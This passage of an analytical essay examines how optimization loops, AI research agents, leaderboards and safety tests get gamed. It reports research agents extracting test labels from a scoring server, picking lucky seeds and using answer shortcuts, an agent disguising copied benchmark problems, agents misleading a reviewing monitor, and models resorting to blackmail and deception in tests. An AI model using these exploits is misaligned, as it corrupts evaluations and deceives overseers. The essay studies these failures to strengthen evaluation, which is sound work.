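The effect may be modest, because there are only three attempts and the teacher doesn't share the optimizer's memory. In the essay experiments by Pan and colleagues, scores drifted mainly when the writer and the judge had seen the same history. In the only fully documented run, the teacher accepted the first draft. A direct test would compare patches accepted on the first attempt with those accepted on the third to see which do better on new cases. The published record doesn't include this breakdown or the number of times the teacher rejected a patch.

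The memory also saves very little money. In that run, the exchange between critic, optimizer and teacher used about 15,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), while running the test cases used about 45 million. Using three new optimizers, each given only the critic's diagnosis, would add roughly a tenth of one percent to the cost. They might write worse patches, since they couldn't learn from a fair objection, but the teacher's approval would be easier to interpret. A compromise is to restrict the feedback the optimizer receives. For instance, *SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026) filters a verifier's findings before showing them to the model that proposes changes to a skill.

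### What nineteen cases can show

The best evidence that PROCTOR produces real improvements comes from its largest suite, 100 cases in which an agent edits contracts. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, and defends a claim of generalisation only for this suite.

That seems too confident, because a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases. Even if the new prompt fixed two cases and broke none, luck alone would produce this result one time in four under the test Wang and colleagues used. The held-out result is consistent with a real gain of eleven points, but also with a much smaller one. Also, a language model judges the free-form edits in this suite, which Wahi calls the arrangement most exposed to judge bias. The gain could therefore come from better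 edits or from edits that suit the judge.

The evidence about improving the judge is similarly limited. Four rounds of rewriting its rubric for code quality failed to raise exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraints on what a judge can do work better than instructions about what to value. But the final version matched the reference ratings on only three more of the 54 repositories than the original rubric did, and these results come from single runs. Human engineers rated only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to imitate them rated the rest.

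The final prompt matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 repositories used for tuning, which implies that it matched about 41% on the other 39. Either overfitting or the switch from human to model ratings could explain the gap.

The documented failures don't depend on such small differences. A single case is enough to establish that a loop can delete a correct rule or promote an empty rubric, and the cause of the jump from 68.1% to 100% was visible in the agents' logs. It is less certain how well the safeguards work, because the report comes from one person, covers one model family and an internal system that others can't inspect, and doesn't include a comparison with the same loop running without its safeguards. On the contract-editing suite, lawyers could provide a useful check with fairly little effort by grading edits made with the old and new prompts without knowing which prompt produced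 which.

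## Research agents with access to a scoring server

Wahi's system keeps tools away from the models that propose changes. A research agent can't work under that restriction because it has to write code, train models and run experiments to test its ideas. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave nine such agents an open research problem and a server that scored their answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how well the agents did and how they gamed the score.

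### The problem and its score

The problem was *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a weaker model (the teacher) provides labels to train a stronger one (the student). It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small and open; the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to learn which of two chat replies was better. A student that imitates its teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes, so a good method has to draw on what the student already knows.

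The measure of success is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which EleutherAI, an AI research group, writes as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

All three terms are scores on a test set. "Weak" is the teacher's score, and "ceiling" is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% after learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.25.

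Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, which took about 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. In the example above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

### Who received the scores

The researchers removed the correct training and test labels from the agents' sandboxes. An agent trained a student on the teacher's labels, then sent the student's predictions on the test questions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agent could do this any number of times. The student never received a correct label or a score.

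The agents saw every score, though, and chose the next method, settings and random seed. They also posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code, so what one agent learned from a score could reach the other eight.

Much of the agents' work was real research. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two replies swapped places, which requires no correct labels.

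### Four ways to cheat

Some exploits bypassed the teacher. In a maths task where the student judged whether answers were correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. In a coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from many models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

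Agents also wrote tests for the coding solutions, ran them and took the labels from the results. This is a sensible way to check code, but it doesn't show whether a weak teacher can train a strong student.

The other two exploits used the server. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, picked the student with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The test scores therefore influenced the students' weights, although no training signal contained them. Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

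Agents could also use the server to extract labels one at a time. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could submit the same predictions twice with a single answer changed, and the higher score revealed which answer was correct. Agents did this for the five predictions they estimated were least certain.

None of the researchers had predicted any of this before running the agents. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

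Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries, such as those that used the most-common-answer trick or ran code. The team also kept maths and coding out of the search that produced the 0.97, because agents had found too many ways to solve those tasks without the teacher. These steps protect the 0.97 from the exploits that bypassed the teacher. It is less clear how the team treated lucky seeds, which are hard to separate from ordinary tuning when every agent can submit without limit.

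### Why only a very strict limit helped

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. The researchers give no hacking rates for different limits, but some arithmetic suggests why looser limits would fail.

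Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. Changing one answer moves accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.005, so a score reported to three decimal places reveals the label. Extracting five labels takes six submissions, one for the original predictions and one for each changed answer. If the student would have got half of those five right anyway, the agent gains about 0.01 in PGR. That is a poor use of six submissions if the agent has only ten, but an agent with 200 still has 194 left for its research.

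Choosing among seeds also takes little effort. If scores across seeds follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 therefore removes only about a fifth of the inflation.

The amount of information per score matters as much as the number of scores. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. A hundred such scores could in principle carry as much information as all 1,000 labels, while ten could carry at most a tenth as much. Limiting submissions would not stop an agent from running code to find the answers, since that requires no score.

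Alternatively, the server can reveal less in each answer. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested this with Claude agents that trained models on eight datasets. Some agents saw full validation scores, and others learned only whether a model had beaten their previous best. The agents with one-bit answers did as well or slightly better on fresh data for all eight datasets. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that every best-so-far model's validation accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. The actual gaps on the five classification datasets were at most 1.9 points.

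One-bit feedback alone would not have stopped the label trick. If an agent changes one answer in its best submission and learns that the result improved, it knows the new answer is correct. The cap of seven improvements limits how much an agent can gain this way, and so would Blum and Hardt's rule that a new best submission must beat the previous one by a clear margin. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, the agents also had no copy of the validation questions, so they couldn't edit individual answers.

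Tight submission limits can also improve the research. In *AutoMark* (2026), agents designed watermarks for AI-written text and submitted them to a private grader. In one run, a GPT-6 Astra agent with 11 submissions used ten in about four hours on one scheme and its variants. With one submission left, the next eight agents built and tested 15 new schemes on their own machines before submitting one. In the other run, an Opus 5 agent used all four of its submissions on one scheme. After two rejections, it multiplied its p-values by four and tried again. When later agents had one submission each, all 12 of their schemes were different. These are only two runs, but they suggest that agents with plenty of submissions use the grader to make small adjustments, which is also how an agent would search for the grader's mistakes.

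### Whether the gains were real

Lucky seeds probably can't explain the jump in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. If PGR had a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds (an invented figure), the best of 1,000 would be only about 0.1 too high, although repeating the selection over several generations could add more. The method with a PGR of 0.93 also averages 16 seeds, which reduces the effect of luck.

Wen and colleagues ran a better test by applying two of the methods to other data, the maths and coding tasks, and adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the score of the best human-tuned method on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor there. Luck on the chat test could not have produced a 0.94 on maths, so at least the best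 method contains a real discovery, though its value depends heavily on the task.

New questions of the same kind would have been a weaker test. Half of the researchers' test data came from different or harder sources than the training data, but even that half did not expose the shortcuts in maths and coding, because it contained the same patterns.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a point, within the noise. The technical report identifies this method as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the one that reached 0.97 may still be untested at that scale. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls the tested method the most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's results had vanished in production.

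The failure isn't good evidence of gaming either. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak to help on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too crude. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to discover them, which is a form of overfitting even when no cheating is involved.

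### Ten alignment failures

The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents the broader task of training small open models to behave better. Each team worked on one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy or compliance with disguised harmful requests. Every proposed method got about half an hour of training on one processor, and a separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks.

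For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, which falls further below the ordinary average the more uneven the results are. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero.

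The share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking. On deception, the agents tried 163 methods and the best closed 82%. Chen and colleagues note that picking the best of about 150 noisy results biases the figure upwards. The benchmarks averaged around 200 test examples, so if 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest could score up to nine points above its true level on a single benchmark. That is far too little to explain the 82% result, but luck may account for more of the 26%.

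For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't iterate, because they submitted written plans for others to implement and never received scores to learn from. For three of the failures, no human proposal both passed the check on general capabilities and scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen that result could have changed the plan.

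The choice of averages also makes the difference look larger. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. This compares the best methods from long searches with all of the human first attempts. According to the same account, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat any of these comparisons as a direct contest.

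### How the follow-up guarded against gaming

Several design choices blocked the exploits of April.

| Exploit in April | Change in August |
|---|---|
| Extracting labels by changing one answer | Agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions |
| Running code to find the answers | The scoring program ran the model itself, so only the model could answer |
| Finding a shortcut in one dataset | A method had to improve several benchmarks from different sources |
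| Picking lucky seeds | The rules forbade it, and a monitor looked for it afterwards |

Submissions also took longer, because each new method needed up to half an hour of training, whereas changing one answer in a file had taken almost no time.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), in which agents trained models for public benchmarks that they could download, shows the benefit of hiding the test questions. An audit found 23 cases of contamination or other forbidden shortcuts among five of the agents. Opus 4.6, the model in the April study, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied benchmark problems into the training data and added "_custom" to the function names to hide their origin. In another it looked up which test questions the model it was training had failed and wrote training data for those questions, which an agent that receives only total scores can't do.

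In the August study, a monitor (another copy of Opus 4.8) read each method's code before training. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with a short paper that the agent had to write before seeing any results. Editing approved code cancelled the approval.

These monitors are gates, and the agents received their verdicts. Another monitor read the full records of the work, including the agents' reasoning, only after each run had ended. This gave it an advantage over the gates, because its verdicts couldn't guide the agents during the run.

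This last monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

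The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor could recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that one that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself. The monitoring models came from the same company as the agents, and one was the same model, so the monitors and agents may share blind spots.

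### When nobody cheats

Searching for methods that score well on a benchmark can also make it uninformative, even if no one cheats. Chen and colleagues tested this by having one team reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, using only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three larger teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark and improved their scores on it, but the average change on the unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

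With several benchmarks at once, the gains did carry over. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark, which file permissions kept the agents from seeing. The researchers then used this benchmark as a validation set to choose among the leading methods, so they ran a separate final test with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in nearly every case.

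Between the middle of the ranking and the winner, benchmark scores rose a good deal, but Petri audit scores barely changed. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. The later gains may have been specific to the benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure and leave the question open.

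The checks for side effects also came under optimization pressure. To pass, a model had to score no worse than the untrained model on three capability tests, allowing for measurement error. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every winner passed because the check could detect only drops of at least roughly 11 to 13 points.

In two week-long runs on larger models, a further check limited how often a model could refuse harmless requests. Refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and the check blocked many methods that had outscored the eventual winners. One winner's estimated refusal score was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, but it passed because the lower end of its margin of error was exactly 1.024. The other winner passed by 0.001. Such narrow passes are to be expected when refusals raise the score and the search keeps the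 highest-scoring method that passes. The limit then roughly determines how much the winner refuses, and measurement error helps decide which methods pass.

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model closed 72%. Petri had served as an independent test of the small models, but it could not do so here because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score.

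## People who keep trying: leaderboards, safety tests and red teams

A developer who reads a test result, changes the model and resubmits it also acts as an outer loop, like the engineer who kept rewriting the evaluator's instructions in Anthropic's application builder. People make fewer attempts than programs but can learn more from each one, and usually nobody has to record failed attempts.

### Publishing the best of 27

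The best measurements of this come from Chatbot Arena (now simply Arena), a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

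P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400)).

Leaving ties aside, a model with a lead of 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million votes and a sample of comparisons that they collected from the site between January and March 2025. In March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private models on the site. Google had 10 over the three months, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could look at all its private scores and make only the best model public. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site and submitted a few private models for the study.

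Suppose a developer submits several copies of the same model, whose true score is 1200. Different visitors judge each copy, so the measured scores differ by luck. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a score after v votes is about

(400 / ln 10) × (2 / √v) ≈ 347 / √v,

which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The table shows how far the highest score exceeds 1200 on average.

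| Copies tested | Standard deviations above the average | Points, with 1,000 votes per copy | Points, with 3,000 votes per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

No copy is better than any other, yet a developer who publishes the best of 27 gains 22 points if each has 1,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. By the calculation above, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so luck can explain the 17-point gap. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Judging by the published margins of error, luck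 alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

### Luck, quality and the voters' taste

LMArena disputed the size of the effect. According to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. The 11-point figure is close to the 14 points in the table. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Gains that large would require the variants' scores, which differ through both luck and quality, to have a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

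LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their original plot arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' case, adds that the simulation fails to distinguish a variant that scores highest by luck from one that is better. According to the note, part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model.

Both effects fit into one formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, e the standard deviation due to luck, and c the number from the second column of the table. The winner's measured score then exceeds the variants' average by

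c√(s² + e²),

and the share of this that reflects a better model is s²/(s² + e²). If s is 15 (an invented figure) and e is 11, the best of 27 variants scores 37 points above the average. About 24 of those points are real and 13 are luck. New votes would remove the 13 and leave the 24.

So the operators are right about luck, but the other 24 points show only that Arena's visitors prefer that variant. Llama 4 shows why this matters. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the developer with 27 private variants then made one model public in second place. LMArena said that Meta's entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd, although the scores of neighbouring models often differed very little. The drop suggests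 that a developer can climb a long way by tailoring a model to voters' preferences, and more votes from the same kind of visitor wouldn't expose that. It doesn't measure the benefit of private testing, because the two versions were different models.

Private testing also gives developers material to learn from. Testing three variants on the site instead of one raised the share of prompts Cohere could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain,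 but a developer who reads visitors' requests before building the next variant is still carrying out a directed search. The table above assumes that the developer chose all the variants in advance, so it understates what such a search can achieve.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena agreed to neither. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

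The rule has since become broader but less specific. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, makes any score from anonymous testing preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes after its release. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps that rule. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score has settled. Arena still shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models.

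Two other rules restrict retries more firmly. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The second rule, which directly addresses the confusion over Llama 4, requires a developer who wants a leaderboard score at the moment of an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will make public. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

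New votes correct more of a lucky score if the site discards the old ones. Suppose the top scorer among 27 identical copies of a model has 1,000 votes and a score that luck has raised by 22 points. If the site adds 2,000 new votes and averages them all, about 7 of those points remain. If it uses only the new votes, none remain. Discarding votes is evidently possible, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 the site limited one model's scores on four leaderboards to votes from that month onwards.

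Private testing is not a marginal activity. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

### Winners of ordinary benchmarks

A leaderboard can overstate its winner's ability even if no developer tests privately, because the top-ranked system's score is likely to reflect some luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SOTA or Luck?* on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems had attempted the same 500 software tasks.

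They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and re-ranked the systems each time. The winner of a draw tends to score higher on those tasks than on the full set. The average gap, scaled down because the full set has more tasks, estimates how much luck adds to the official top score. The estimate for the two tied leaders was 0.9 percentage points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the record's 13 rises in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Each of the two leaders kept first place in only about 30% of the draws.

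Xu and colleagues then checked the correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing a winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The errors are larger here partly because each half contains fewer tasks.

Hidden variants make the problem worse, but an outsider doesn't know how many there were. Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many there could have been before luck could explain a published lead, in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* The answer depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed benchmark, all variants answer the same questions, and closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. Testing 27 related variants may then require no more correction for luck than testing 5 to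 19 unrelated ones. On Arena, different voters judge each variant, so similarity limits luck much less.

The similarity between variants is hard to estimate even for models that outsiders can examine. In one family, the correlation between variants was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the score that the leaderboard uses. That score weights two benchmarks equally although one has about ten times as many questions, so luck on the smaller one, where the variants agreed less, dominates it. Assuming a correlation of 0.90 would make hidden testing look much less important than it was.

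Of 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model beats the next, 391 had too little statistical support even if no developer had tested hidden variants. One of the remaining three loses its support if the developer tried three variants. Yang and Chen's guarantee doesn't cover variants that a developer builds after seeing earlier benchmark results, and most developers work this way.

### Safety tests as targets

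In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions, misattribute information or falsely claim to have finished a task. The public ranking gives developers a reason to compete on these measures. Companies were already using safety tests internally to guide development.

Anthropic ran safety evaluations on many snapshots of Claude Opus 4 during training, before releasing the model in 2025. Critics of this process argued that a company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes will always end up with a model that passes, whether or not it is aligned. Researchers who had worked on the assessment replied that it relied mainly on an adaptive search for bad behaviour, not a fixed set of tests, and that Anthropic hadn't tried very hard to make the model pass. They conceded that the same problem would arise if a developer kept adjusting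 a model until the developer's best search methods found no bad behaviour.

Anthropic trained the model directly to refuse harmful requests, but when tests showed that the model would sometimes resort to blackmail, it did not train on similar scenarios. The researchers didn't understand the behaviour and thought that such a fix would be too narrow, so they made only general attempts to improve the model's character. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot, found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version, and never tested the final one. Anthropic expected the final version to do better based on its own tests, but that expectation doesn't replace a test by Apollo.

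Later experiments support the caution about narrow patches. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in its agentic misalignment evaluation, which tests how models behave when they act on their own. The model then misbehaved less often on that evaluation, but no less often on automated audits held out of training. Anthropic calls this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably did generalise, although this material looked much less like the evaluation.

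A test can also influence a model that has never taken it, even when developers use the results sensibly. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, but writes in the model's system card that the findings will inform the release of future models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims in its alignment assessment that there is little risk from contamination or from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. To check this, an outsider would need to know how often developers saw each test's results and what they changed afterwards, across several models.

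### Whether to act on a reserved test

Nearly everyone in this debate wants some tests that nobody trains on, but they disagree about what a developer may do when a model fails one.

The strictest view is that a reserved test should be used only to stop a release. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites two writers whose arguments point this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they detect misbehavior by examining its reasoning.

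These arguments are about training. A rule about releases has a practical problem, because a company whose model fails will probably keep building models, and whatever it changes next will be a response to the failure. The testers can still limit what the company learns by reporting only that the model failed and keeping the transcripts private. But then the developers may have no idea what went wrong, which is a bigger problem the more expensive another training run is.

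A less strict proposal is to train on almost none of the available detectors, use some to compare methods, and reserve the best for raising the alarm. A developer can then improve its methods without making its strongest evidence less reliable. The proposal depends on the reserved detectors having different weaknesses from the rest, and Aether's experiments suggest that a detector can degrade even if nobody consults it.

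Others regard checking a model on a reserved test as ordinary good practice, which MacDermott's argument supports as long as the attempts are independent. On this view, what matters is how developers fix a model that fails. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that when a judge catches misbehaviour, developers should have the judge describe the problem at several levels of generality, extract a principle, and train the model on that principle instead of penalising what the judge saw. The post also notes that the next attempt's chances depend on how far back developers restart training, since a model resumed from a late snapshot may inherit most of the old one's problems.

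Anthropic's experiment fits this last view best, because the material that generalised was the least like the test. It also partly supports the strict view, since training on similar cases, the repair most developers would try first, mainly raised the test score. One company's results on one kind of misbehaviour can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a passed test is much weaker evidence when the repair resembled the test.

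### When to check

A detector that weakens during training usually does so gradually. A developer who checks it only at the end may find that it no longer works. Checking it several times along the way could let the developer notice the decline and stop training, but each check is also a chance to adjust the training until the detector stops flagging anything.

Much depends on what the developer has committed to do with the results. Suppose the developer runs MacDermott's test on five snapshots of a model, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass the test. For simplicity, assume that the model is either aligned in all five snapshots or misaligned in all five, and that the five results are independent.

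| Rule | Aligned models released | Misaligned models released | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only the last snapshot | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Release any snapshot that passes | over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Release only if all five pass | 59% | 0.001% | about 59,000 |

Five checks make the result much weaker evidence under one rule and much stronger under the other. Real snapshots of a model resemble one another and tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects would keep their direction but be far smaller, and the 59,000 figure is not credible.

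The demanding rule wrongly rejects 41% of the aligned models. A developer who has just lost a large training run to what looks like a false alarm will be tempted to relax the rule, and doing so after seeing the results moves the company towards the second row. A compromise is to let an early failure trigger a different, more thorough test that the developer hasn't used before. The first test is then used only to determine when to look more closely, so the developer has less reason to tune against it.

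### Red teams as a record of search

A red team is a group of people who try to break a system on behalf of its owner. The more attacks they try without success, the stronger the evidence that the safeguard is reliable, because they were searching for exactly the mistakes that would make it unreliable. Repeated attempts by a developer have the opposite effect, since a pass is weaker evidence when the developer has tried more models.

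A statement that a safeguard survived red teaming therefore means little without the amount of effort. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 100 people spend 20 hours each attacking a safeguard and none succeeds. If successes arrive at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about

3 / 2,000,

or one success for every 670 hours or so. Attackers who later put in 20,000 hours could still succeed up to 30 times at that rate. If the red team had spent only 100 hours, the same clean record would be compatible with a success every 33 hours.

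The rate won't be constant, because people learn from their failures. How quickly they learn depends on what they can see, and someone with the safeguard's design documents may make more progress in a day than someone without them does in a month. A useful record would therefore include the number of participants, their hours, their experience, the feedback they received and how many succeeded.

It should also separate attempts from before and after any change to the defences. For example, a red team might break a system five times in 1,000 hours, then only once in another 1,000 hours after the developer fixes each weakness. The system may have become safer, or the team may have run out of ideas. If a new team of similar skill then breaks it four times in 1,000 hours, it is more likely that the first team ran out of ideas. When Apollo tested Claude Code's classifier, it partly dealt with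 this problem by keeping a second set of attacks from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes this kind of repair as part of its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic tests the classifiers that guard its models through bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses) and other red teaming, fixes the jailbreaks it finds, and keeps looking for widely available ones that work on almost any request. Each fix improves the system, but the testing that found the weakness is then evidence about the old version.

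The scope of a red team's attacks matters as much as its effort. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, was corrected three days after publication to clarify that the red-teaming had covered one key component of the company's monitoring system, not all of it. Even if a component withstands every attack, the system around it may fail to pass on an alert or may not cover some activity. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that two researchers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week test.

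### Limiting what people learn from a gate

Having an outside evaluator run the test is one way to separate the people who want a model to pass from those who decide whether it does. For a pilot version of its risk reports, Anthropic gave METR and an internal stress-testing team access to unpublished evidence. Both reviews endorsed Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. The reviews influenced the report, and the exercise also led Anthropic to change how it trained its models, with the aim of making their reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

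That is good evidence that outside reviewers can change what a company does, but it isn't evidence that their verdicts stay independent. The change to training is a feedback path, because a reviewer who returns for the next model examines something that earlier reviews helped to shape. This may be harmless if the advice was general, but a company that wants a fresh opinion should sometimes bring in a reviewer whose methods it hasn't seen. The reviewer also has to test the version that the company releases, which didn't happen with Apollo and Claude Opus 4.

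Setting a threshold in advance prevents a developer from deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the score, but only if the wording stays fixed. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded one of its capability thresholds and described the change as a clarification. The new wording appears to set a higher bar, and if it does, a model could cross the old threshold without crossing the new one. Publishing the result under both wordings would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

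The strongest measurements concern tests that a developer uses only once. Xu and colleagues chose a winner on half of a benchmark and scored it on the other half, so the luck that had made it the winner didn't affect the second score. LMArena's new votes work the same way, as long as the average excludes the old ones. Making a benchmark larger is less efficient, since halving the expected inflation in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks. The drawback of single-use tests is that someone has to keep writing new ones.

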